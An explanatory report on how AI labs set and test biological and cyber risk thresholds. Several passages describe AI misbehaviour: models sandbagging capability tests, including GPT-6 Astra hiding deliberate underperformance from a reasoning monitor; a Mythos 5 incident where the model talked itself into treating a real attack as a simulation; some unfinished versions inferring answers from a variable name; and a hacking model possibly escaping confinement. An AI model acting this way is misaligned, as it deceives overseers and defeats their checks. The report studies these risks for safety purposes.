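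### What twenty failures prove

Suppose a company gives a model 20 attempts at breaking into a practice network, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20. The usual method is to find the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

If a model fails all 20 attempts, the company can be 95 percent confident that its success rate is below about 14 percent. This is not very reassuring, because a model that succeeds one time in ten would still fail all 20 attempts about 12 percent of the time.

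To lower the upper bound to 1 percent, the company needs n straight failures, where 0.99^n is at most 0.05. So n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or about 298.1, which rounds up to 299.

| Attempts, all failures | 95 percent upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14 percent |
| 59 | 5 percent |
| 299 | 1 percent |
| 2,995 | 0.1 percent |

A single success among the 299 would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

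If a model succeeds in 1 percent of attempts, an attacker who makes 299 attempts has a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts matter a great deal in hacking, where they are often cheap and the attacker usually knows at once whether one has worked. They matter less for biological weapons, because each attempt takes much longer and may end without a clear sign of success or failure. Showing that a model's success rate is below 1 percent is therefore more reassuring in biology than in cybersecurity.

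More attempts reduce the statistical uncertainty, but they don't show whether the company chose the right task. Even after 299 failures, the model might do better at a task outside the test, such as attacking a network with older software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the testers used the same badly written prompt 299 times, the failures mostly reflect the prompt rather than the model's ability.

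### Safety margins and the timing of tests

A test measures what a model can do on one day, but the model keeps improving. The company therefore needs a safety margin wide enough to cover the progress the model might make before the next test.

Suppose a company fears a model that can complete a task in 80 percent of attempts. It tests every six months, and its models' success rates have been doubling every two months. The rate could rise eightfold between tests, so the company has to act at 10 percent. Twenty attempts would not be enough to reliably detect a rate that low.

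Anthropic originally set its margin at a factor of six in "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. It dropped the figure in October 2024. Reviewing its first year under the policy, the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and that it could not confidently predict a margin with its techniques. At the same time, it doubled the maximum interval between full assessments from three months' worth of improvements to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. Anthropic's 2025 policy required only that a model be "sufficiently far away" from a threshold.

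Six months is a long time at the current pace of AI development. In September 2026, the same month Anthropic published the system card for the 5.1 models, METR (2026) examined an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and believed it was already a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with answers that testers can verify.

Tests just before release also come too late for some risks. By then employees may have been using the model for months, and a thief could have copied the weights. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, its flagship at the time. Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of finding that the model significantly raises the risks from misaligned behaviour or automated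 research. If an internal model is much better only at weapons biology, Anthropic does not have to publish an analysis until the model's public release. This is partly reasonable, because a few thousand employees are less likely to include a bioterrorist than millions of customers. But for months the public depends on Anthropic to keep the model from being stolen, while nobody outside the company knows what it can do.

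### Matching a determined attacker

Test scores depend on the tester's effort as well as on the model. A determined attacker might spend months on a task, with specialised tools and thousands of attempts, so a tester who types in one plain question will underestimate the danger. Anthropic used to set aside a fixed 1 percent of compute for elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do. In October 2024 it replaced that figure with a requirement to match the effort it expected from adversaries. The current version of its policy contains neither rule. Matching adversaries is the better rule in principle, but the company has to decide which adversary to match, because someone with stolen weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, while a subscriber can only write prompts.

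A low score may mean only that the model declined to answer, so companies test a "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes it refuse. But this version may be weaker in other ways. Anthropic's biology red-teamers generally used an early helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, and the company suspects that this version had more pronounced lapses in scientific judgement than the finished model. Those lapses were a main reason for placing the model below the novel-weapons threshold, so Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in that conclusion.

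An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* ("CB" stands for chemical and biological), found another possible weakness in a test of biological sequence design. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model could use a million tokens, worth about $50. The review estimated that the humans had between two and ten times the model's resources. It asked Anthropic to raise the token budget or to show how the score changes as the budget grows. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the test has not found the model's limit. The review still agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably did not cross the threshold.

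Anthropic had already admitted in 2024 that some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.

### How tests stop working

A benchmark is saturated when models do so well that it can no longer separate a capable model from a dangerous one. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that it would need to write more hard tasks to put an upper limit on what the model could do. On the virology questions mentioned above, expert virologists average 22 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent. If the next model scores 65 percent, that result will not help determine whether it could guide a novice. A company has to build the next test before the current one saturates, and the outside review raised the concern that Anthropic seemed to have introduced no new automated test for novel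 weapons since May 2026.

Test material can also end up in a model's training data, which is always a danger with public question sets such as those xAI listed in 2025. A high score may then reflect memory rather than ability. In a test of dangerous capability, this overstates the risk, which is the safer error, although it gives the company an excuse to dismiss a worrying result. In a test of refusals, it can make the model look safer than it is, because a model trained on the test's forbidden questions may refuse those and answer close variants. Anthropic avoids the problem in some of its 2026 biology tests by using genetic sequences that its partner, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, has never published. However, keeping the sequences secret means that outsiders can't run the tests.

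A harder problem arises when models recognise that they are being tested. xAI warned in 2025 that a model may then change its behaviour, intentionally or not. If a model deliberately did badly, a rule-out test would be worthless, because any calculation based on the 20 failures would measure only how consistently the model held back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its analysis of misaligned models that awareness of testing may be more common than the company believes.

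Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real environment as a test. A 2026 letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress quotes the company's account of a testing incident involving Mythos 5. The model correctly reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". According to the letter, the earliest of these incidents took place in April 2026, and Anthropic did not detect it for about three months. So a company can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model identified it as a test, because a model may reach the same conclusion in a real environment.

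### Moving the threshold

A company can also keep its tests and change the threshold. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised its definition of the novel-weapons threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later, METR published its evaluation of Mythos 5. In its own summary of the model's risks, Anthropic decided that it did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

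The wording of the threshold probably mattered. A threshold that Anthropic added in March 2025 covered models that could substantially uplift a moderately resourced state's weapons development. The current threshold requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team would no longer need to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists. A model could meet the older threshold without meeting the current one. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers, which sounds much closer to the 2025 wording.

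None of this proves that Anthropic changed the threshold so that a model would fall below it. Definitions ought to improve as people learn more about the threat, and the company logged the change publicly and extended its safeguards for Mythos 5 anyway. But readers can't tell from the dates whether a company changed a definition to improve it or to suit itself. Companies could settle this by assessing the first model after any change under both the old and new wording, and publishing both results.

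### Words or numbers

People have to interpret a threshold like "functionally substitute", and they may disagree. When three chemistry experts graded Mythos 5.1, two thought its help was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it 0 out of 4.

A numerical limit seems to offer a testable threshold. An early draft from xAI (2025) suggested a limit of 15 percent on the virology questions, though a model could stay under it either by knowing little or by refusing to answer. By December 2025, xAI had a firmer criterion, which was to deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. Anyone with the queries and access to the model could check this in an afternoon. As the table above shows, 59 refusals in a row would establish with 95 percent confidence that the model meets the criterion.

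But this limit measured the safeguards, not what the model could do if someone got past them. It was also loose, because if a model answers restricted queries at random 5 percent of the time, a person who asks 20 of them has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer. xAI did not publish the queries, so outsiders could not judge whether they were difficult cases. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of an earlier version with the same limit, pointed out that xAI had not specified whether the limit applied to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals, or reported whether it met the limit.

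The version of the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 no longer includes the number. Instead, xAI (2026) bases its final decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The framework mentions risk tiers but does not define them, and it no longer names the benchmarks xAI uses.

Numerical thresholds are easier to verify than worded ones if the company shows the test and the result to someone independent. They are also easier to game, because a company can pick soft questions or train the model on similar ones. It is harder to train a model to satisfy a panel of experts judging a worded threshold, and the experts may notice a danger that no one thought to test for. But a company can stretch the meaning of a worded threshold after the results come in.

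Anthropic objects to fixing the tests in advance because they may miss new risks or trigger action too early, and because the best tests change too often for its board to approve each one. These are fair reasons not to let a score alone decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but weaker reasons not to let it decide who bears the burden of proof. A company could keep a threshold described in words, set numerical marks in advance, and agree to treat any model that exceeds them as over the threshold unless an outside reviewer accepts the case that it isn't. Anthropic already has the written threshold and the numerical marks, but no rule connecting them.

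## Biological weapons: the thresholds and the test results

A biological threshold usually specifies who the model helps, what that help lets them do, and which other tools the company compares the model with. The table gives these details for five companies. The rows for OpenAI and Anthropic follow their definitions as of September 2026, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. The other rows use wording from 2025, mostly from the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025).

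| Threshold | Who gets help | To do what | Compared with | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | a novice with basic technical training | make a known biological or chemical threat | tools of 2021 | 2026 |
| OpenAI, Critical | an expert, or nobody if the model works alone | develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process unaided | no baseline given | 2026 |
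| Anthropic, CB-1 | someone with basic technical training | make a known biological or chemical weapon | online resources of 2023 (in the 2025 wording) | 2026 |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | a well-funded team that lacks a rare expert | develop a new weapon with consequences like COVID-19 or worse | best models of 2023 | 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | an attacker with few resources | cause mass casualties | a world without generative AI | 2025 |
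| Meta | small groups with low or moderate skill | carry out complex biological and chemical laboratory work | resources currently available | 2025 |
| Amazon | a non-expert | reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | public research and tools | 2025 |

Google DeepMind and Meta have revised their frameworks since May 2025, so anyone judging one of their recent models should check which version applied when the model was released.

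### Novices with known weapons, experts with new ones

All five companies have a threshold for models that could help people with little training make known biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic have another for models that could help create new ones. Far more people could try to make a known weapon with a model's help, but governments have had decades to prepare for known agents. Very few people could design a new weapon, but existing vaccines and diagnostic tests might not work against it.

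OpenAI ranks helping a novice with a known biological threat as High, one level below helping an expert with a highly dangerous new one, which it ranks as Critical. Microsoft put both at its top level in the 2025 wording that the Frontier Model Forum quotes. OpenAI's ranking determines when it requires safeguards, which is before release for a High model and during development as well for a Critical one.

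The few publicly known cases of suspected misuse involve trained people. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, counts five cases, including a researcher who was studying how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals. Such research can also help governments prepare for a pandemic, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the researcher meant any harm. A company with a threshold only for novices would have no measure of how much its model helps experts, though five cases are too few to show that experts are the greater danger.

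### How companies settled on novices

In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum compared the frameworks of six members and found slight variations on one biological threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them.

The forum reasoned that unskilled attackers lack specialised knowledge, can't work out why an experiment has failed, and need someone to take them through the procedure. A model can provide all of this help, but not the laboratory and dangerous materials an attacker also needs, so the forum concluded that information alone may not be enough. It therefore recommended using the novice threshold mainly to decide when a company should investigate further or add safeguards. This makes the threshold an early warning, some way below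 the point at which risk becomes intolerable.

The forum suggests judging whether a model has reached the threshold by testing five abilities: reasoning about possible threats at an expert level, helping to acquire materials and equipment, helping with design and troubleshooting, helping with release, and carrying out biological research autonomously. It recommends considering the results together, because a strong score on one ability is weak evidence that a model has reached the threshold. For example, a model that excels at troubleshooting but can't help anyone obtain materials may not give most novices enough help to succeed.

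The forum left open what "significantly" means, how much evidence is enough, and how test scores translate into risk. It also pointed out that vague words like "significant" make companies' thresholds hard to compare.

### Whether chemical weapons share the threshold

OpenAI and Anthropic each use one set of thresholds for both chemical and biological weapons. This keeps their frameworks simple, but the worst chemical attack would probably kill far fewer people than the worst epidemic, because a chemical weapon can't spread from person to person.

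For this reason, OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and also uses the results as indicators of chemical ability. None of the ten tests it lists in this category for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, measures chemical ability directly. Relying on biology results is safe if the model is at least as good at biology as at chemistry, but a model that was much better at chemistry could cross the chemical half of the threshold while scoring low on biology. Anthropic does ask chemistry experts to grade its models' help. A separate chemical threshold would require another set of tests, but it would let a company set a limit that reflects the smaller harm from chemical weapons.

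### From a written plan to a laboratory

The first important test of the novice threshold came in May 2025, when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. The model's system card describes a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had ordinary internet access, and another could also use Opus 4 without its safeguards. Graders gave the internet-only group an average of 25 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent, about two and a half times as much.

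Each group had only eight to ten people, who wrote plans but did no laboratory work. Anthropic could not conclude from this that Opus 4 would enable a novice to make a weapon. It had ruled this out for earlier models but could not for Opus 4, so it released the model under stricter protections called ASL-3.

OpenAI soon did the same. In June 2025 its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the High level, according to Fortune (2025), though he did not think models could yet help create entirely new threats. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it treated the model as High but said it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, according to a copy of the statement kept by the page-tracking site ConductAtlas.

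In a much larger trial that summer, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models or the internet alone (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The participants attempted tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

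The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. On the cell-growing task, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

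### Why knowledge tests and the laboratory disagree

By the time Hong and colleagues published, several models could beat most specialists on written questions about laboratory work. Such a model can still fail to help novices, because written questions leave out much of the difficulty. In the virology questions that many companies use, an expert has already noticed that an experiment went wrong and described the relevant details. A novice might miss the problem or leave out the detail that explains it. The novice also has to carry out the model's advice by hand, and may not recognise when it is wrong.

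The trial's main result, "no significant difference," is also much less precise than it sounds, because only nine people completed the core tasks. A rough 95 percent range for the model's effect runs from cutting the success rate by more than three-quarters to nearly tripling it, which includes the 2.5-fold gain in Anthropic's planning trial. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many participants in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 percent.

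Participants used the models available in mid-2025, and both the models and people's skill in using them have since improved. The result is good evidence that chatbots had not made laboratory work easy for novices by the summer of 2025, but it is weak evidence about a model released in November 2026.

In principle, a company should use the laboratory trial to judge whether a model crosses a threshold for novices, because the trial measures what the threshold describes. But it should rely on a trial to clear a model only if the trial tested a comparable model and had enough participants to rule out the increase the company considers intolerable. The trial by Hong and colleagues meets neither condition for current models. Until a trial meets both, high scores on knowledge tests are a reasonable ground for keeping safeguards on.

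Some biologists will object that this rule keeps restrictions in place indefinitely, because models are unlikely to get worse at answering questions. That would be true if companies never ran new trials, so a company that blocks legitimate research based on written tests has some obligation to fund trials that could show the restrictions are unnecessary. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High as a precaution and acknowledges that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion".

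### How OpenAI decides that a model can help novices

OpenAI believes that one of the main obstacles for novices is practical laboratory skill, especially the unwritten knowledge that scientists pick up by doing the work. For GPT-6 Astra, it therefore supplements expert red-teaming, outside testing and earlier laboratory studies with four written tests of troubleshooting. On three of the tests, the trigger is the score that 80 percent of human experts fall below. On the other, it is the score experts would get if they always gave their most common answer.

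| Test for High | Questions | Trigger | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Since refusals can hide what a model knows, OpenAI also calculates an upper estimate, in the last column, by counting every refusal as correct. On the test of unwritten knowledge, this puts the model above the trigger. It answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, and OpenAI added 16 that it had refused or only partly answered. The model got 38 of the other 44 questions right, or 86 percent, which is also above the trigger. Unless the 16 questions were much harder, it probably would have passed without refusing.

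With the adjustment, three of Astra's four scores exceed their triggers, which OpenAI considers enough to treat the model as High. Astra would not count as High if OpenAI required a model to pass all four tests. OpenAI suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed are saturated, and it may retire them. Oddly, Astra scores below the best experts on published protocols, even though the procedures are public.

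The triggers also compare models with human experts, so they don't show how much a novice's chance of success rises when a model beats 80 percent of virologists. This weakness has limited consequences for this threshold, because the decision leans towards caution and the safeguards already exist.

### Mythos 5.2 and the missing expert

Anthropic's higher threshold requires it to judge whether a model can replace one of the few specialists who can guide work on a new weapon. In November 2026, the company decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 could not. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each new system card, quotes the main results.

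In a test of Mythos 5.2, sixteen people worked on a scenario involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another sixteen on one involving rare earths. Both scenarios were harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Participants had 16 hours and access to the model. Afterwards, 27 of the 32 thought the task would have been impossible in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

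If a working day is eight hours and teams using the earlier model also had 16 hours, the estimated speed-up rose from about four times to seven and a half times. This large gain partly explains why the decision is uncomfortable, though the estimate is based on the graders' opinions and not on a control group.

Anthropic concluded from the quality of the work that the model fell short. No report in this exercise or earlier ones had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model often cited research that was only superficially relevant, and it mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas. Anthropic found it highly capable at literature review and computational analysis, but poor at judging novelty and which technical details matter.

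The decision follows from the threshold's wording. A leading specialist judges which ideas are worth pursuing, and a fast assistant without that judgement doesn't replace one. A threshold based on acceleration might have given a different answer. Under Anthropic's 2025 wording, for example, a model could count as giving too much help to a state weapons programme by "substantially accelerating existing processes". A team that already has the specialist could still benefit a great deal from finishing fifteen days' work in two.

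Anthropic also limits who can use the model's full biological abilities. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), biomedical organisations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2, while Fable 5.2, the same model with stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards, is available to everyone.

### OpenAI's tests for new threats

Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had also begun to give some users more access to biological capabilities than others. Around June 2026, it made GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a specialised biology model, available only to "trusted organizations", including qualified research institutes and government partners, according to the model's system card. With GPT-5.6, whose system card followed in July, OpenAI reserved the most sensitive biological capabilities for trusted users. It rated GPT-5.6 High in biology, so these controls came before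 any model had reached the Critical level.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra four tests of whether it could predict the results of biological experiments. The company considers this a rough proxy for the ability to design dangerous agents. Three of the tests use unpublished laboratory data, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

| Test for Critical | Trigger | GPT-6 Astra | Astra without refusal training | GPT-5.6 Sol |
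|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble | 0.60 | 0.53 | no figure | 0.53 |
| How mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| How well coronaviruses enter animal cells | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| How viruses and bacterial DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 | no figure |

Astra did not reach any of the triggers, so OpenAI kept it at High. It scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on two of the tests and higher on the one about mutations. In the same system card, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. Progress can be faster in one dangerous field than in another, which is a good reason to keep separate thresholds.

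The triggers are uncertain. OpenAI set the newer three through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says they were difficult to set. Astra and its predecessor would both have met a trigger of 0.50 on the gene-therapy test. The coronavirus result would change only with a much larger shift in its trigger. The results that fell far short of their triggers therefore deserve more weight than the one that fell just short.

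OpenAI is retiring two tests whose scores may not reflect a model's ability. In one, the model had to identify which of five protein designs would bind to a target, without knowing that only one would. Astra scored zero and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 percent. A model that knew to choose exactly one could expect about 20 percent by guessing, so low scores on this test may not show a lack of ability. Some unfinished versions worked out that there was only one correct design from a variable name that included "single_true". In the other test, models designed DNA sequences, which were scored using another AI model's predictions. OpenAI worried that a model could raise its score by imitating the scoring model's mistakes.

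The four current tests also cover only part of the threshold. They don't measure whether a model can produce creative ideas, which OpenAI names as another bottleneck, or complete the whole engineering process without human help, which is another way to count as Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) began to fill this gap. Turner quotes the additions in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

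In one exercise, two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an early-stage attacker without specialised knowledge. They found that the model struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel scenarios. This resembles Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5.2, and the agreement is useful because the companies tested different models in different ways. But the Critical threshold is about experts, and such prompts are a poor test of what an expert could achieve.

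In another exercise, the model worked alone in a simulated laboratory, using harmless organisms, on a task that would take weeks in reality. OpenAI has not yet set a trigger for this test, meaning a result it agrees in advance to treat as concerning. A model could therefore do very well at one of the two things that define Critical without its result on this test counting as concerning.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in biology as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that scores fell slightly on the High tests and improved slightly on balance on the Critical ones. He doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating but was "not so confident" that it didn't.

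### Whether the tests would catch a sudden jump

Mowshowitz accepts the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but is less confident about the next models. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold them back, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

A hypothetical example shows how such a jump could happen. Suppose a weapons project needs both sound analysis and sound judgement, and a model provides the analysis 90 percent of the time but the judgement only 5 percent of the time. If the two are independent, the model provides both 4.5 percent of the time. Raising the judgement figure to 50 percent would raise the combined figure tenfold, to 45 percent, but tests of analysis would show no change. Since both companies now rely on poor judgement or a lack of new ideas to place their models below the top threshold, they need to measure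 these weaknesses most often.

A model that deliberately scored badly would make the problem worse. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous capabilities, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the answers it deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that was covertly underperforming. The experiment shows that Astra can hide deliberate underperformance when told to, but not whether it would do so without being told.

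SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models "rather than a distinct step change in biological capabilities". The model scored about 61 percent on the outside nonprofit's virology questions, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra, but did worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio had the model for less than three weeks before delivering its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. The results make an unnoticed jump in this model's biological capabilities less likely, but they can't show whether similar tests would give warning of the next jump.

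A company can better answer Mowshowitz by applying safeguards before it knows whether a model has crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. If the relevant safeguards are already working, failing to detect that a model has crossed does less harm. gentic.news argues that uncertain measurements bias companies towards concluding that a model has not crossed the threshold, and suggests intermediate warning levels. For Mythos 5.2, a feasibility score of 5 out of 10 could be one such level, requiring new safeguards without implying that the model had replaced an expert.

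### Specialised biological tools

Biologists also use AI models that learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. These tools can design new proteins or predict how a mutation changes an existing one. Universities and small companies build many of them and often publish the weights. Most such tools don't explain laboratory procedures, so a threshold about helping novices hardly applies to them. Most of their developers haven't written safety frameworks.

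In December 2026, the American research institute RAND proposed "if-then" rules for these tools. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Berke, Haydon and colleagues, 2026) points out that no existing mechanism ties protections to specific advances in the technology. Each rule would link a hazardous capability and its risk threshold to a policy response. Governments would choose the response before the capability arrives, and could start preparing for it. This resembles the companies' frameworks, but a government can apply the rules to a whole class of tools, whoever made them.

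Panjabi also argues for agreeing on triggers and responses in advance. If someone orders a worrying AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier, he proposes watermarks and tracing for biological design tools. If there is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires, he proposes wider screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories. The first pair shows a practical difficulty with if-then rules. Without the watermark, a supplier might not know that AI had generated the sequence, so the response has to be in place before anyone can observe the trigger.

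Screening at the physical stage is especially important for tools with published weights, since nobody can withdraw them. Panjabi argues that AI has not yet removed the need for synthesised DNA, equipment and a laboratory. Each still gives a government a chance to intervene after a dangerous design exists.

General-purpose models make it harder to have a separate scheme for specialised tools, because they can use the tools and increasingly rebuild them. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra access to several specialised models in its test of how viruses and bacterial DNA evolve. SecureBio asked a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards to reproduce biological AI tools from the scientific papers describing them, and the reproductions achieved between 78 and 107 percent of the published performance, depending on the task. Withholding a dangerous tool's weights therefore offers less protection if its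 developers publish the method in full. A company testing a general-purpose model should also give it the best specialised tools available, because a capable attacker would do the same.

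## Cyberattacks: the thresholds and the test results

A cyber threshold usually describes which systems a model could break into and how much of the attack it could carry out alone. Some thresholds mention zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws that the maintainers do not yet know about. Some also mention "hardened" systems, which have extra defences that make flaws harder to exploit.

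In the table, OpenAI's rows follow the definitions it used for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Google DeepMind's row follows Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. The rows for Meta and Amazon use wording from 2025, and Meta has since replaced its framework.

| Threshold | Who gets help | To do what | Against which targets | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | anyone who wants to run more attacks | automate whole attacks, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | "reasonably hardened" targets (for whole attacks) | 2026 |
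| OpenAI, Critical | nobody, or someone who supplies only a general goal | develop zero-day exploits of every severity, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack | many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets | 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | not specified | carry out high-impact attacks that add expected harm on a severe scale | not specified | 2026 |
| Meta | not specified, because the model automates the work | break into a company's whole network, or exploit critical zero-days before defenders can patch them | networks and popular software with best-practice security | 2025 |
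| Amazon | a moderately skilled attacker | discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | not specified | 2025 |

In its framework, OpenAI worries that a model at the High threshold could tip the balance towards attackers by automating existing kinds of attack and greatly increasing their number. A model at the Critical threshold could let one person hack military or industrial systems with methods that defenders have never seen.

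The High threshold also covers a danger inside the company. A model that can hack and work alone for long periods might get past the software that confines and monitors it, and OpenAI could then lose track of every other risk the model poses. The framework therefore requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses a High model internally on a large scale.

Google DeepMind's threshold is the hardest to test because it depends on how much harm would result, not on a specific hacking ability. But it has the same clear baseline as the company's biological threshold, while OpenAI's cyber definitions have none.

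### Companies without a cyber threshold

Anthropic tests its models for hacking ability but has no formal threshold for it. Its policy history, last updated in May 2026, lists thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research, but none for cyberattacks. Nvidia, Cohere and Naver also had no cyberattack threshold in METR's 2025 comparison, and xAI's current framework does not define its risk tiers.

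Anthropic nevertheless made the best-known decision to restrict a model because of its hacking ability. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in important software. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called this decision "responsible, yet ultimately voluntary" in *After Mythos*.

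No threshold in Anthropic's policy required the restriction. The closest thing to a rule was a clarification, effective 2 April 2026, confirming that the company could still take protective measures the policy did not require. Anthropic has kept this two-track arrangement for its later Mythos and Fable models.

A company can therefore act cautiously without a threshold. But outsiders couldn't predict the decision, and they can't check whether Anthropic will treat the next model the same way. Without a threshold, a company can also lift a restriction quietly more easily, because it never said what level of ability justified it.

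### Why a cyber threshold is hard to place

Defenders and attackers need many of the same skills. Defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and they often build a working exploit to show that the flaw is serious enough to prioritize. A security tester may therefore need to ask an AI model for exactly what a criminal would ask for, whereas a biologist can do much useful research without learning how to release a pathogen.

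Software flaws also get patched. Google cites "the potential for automated cyber-defense and social adaptation" as a reason not to recommend stronger security for the weights of models that reach its cyber threshold, even though well-resourced states might want to steal them. This argument is weaker for a stolen model than for a stolen exploit, because a patch makes one exploit useless but a thief with the model can use it to look for the next flaw. Some industrial equipment also runs for years without updates because its owners can't easily switch it off.

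The harm from a successful attack depends heavily on the target. The same flaw could let someone deface a hobbyist's website or shut down a water company. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI based its safeguards on three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system costing billions of dollars. A test of whether a model can exploit a flaw does not show which of these systems an attacker could reach with it.

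The number of simultaneous attacks matters too. Suppose a software company releases a patch, and its customers take 30 days to install it. A gang that breaks into two customers a day will reach 60 in that time. If the gang instead runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each copy breaks into one customer a day, it could reach 30,000. That is 500 times as many customers, even though each copy is half as fast as the gang. A test that measures one attack on one network would not show this difference.

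An attacker can split a job into requests that each look harmless and spread them over several sessions and accounts, so OpenAI assesses cyber misuse at the level of whole campaigns. This is sensible, but the danger of a campaign depends partly on how many copies of the model a person can run and for how long, and no capability threshold in the table specifies either.

### From puzzles to working exploits

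The simplest practical tests are capture-the-flag competitions, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve hidden text. Models improved at these quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 percent on one in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI began planning as though each new model might reach the High threshold, and first treated a model as High in February 2026.

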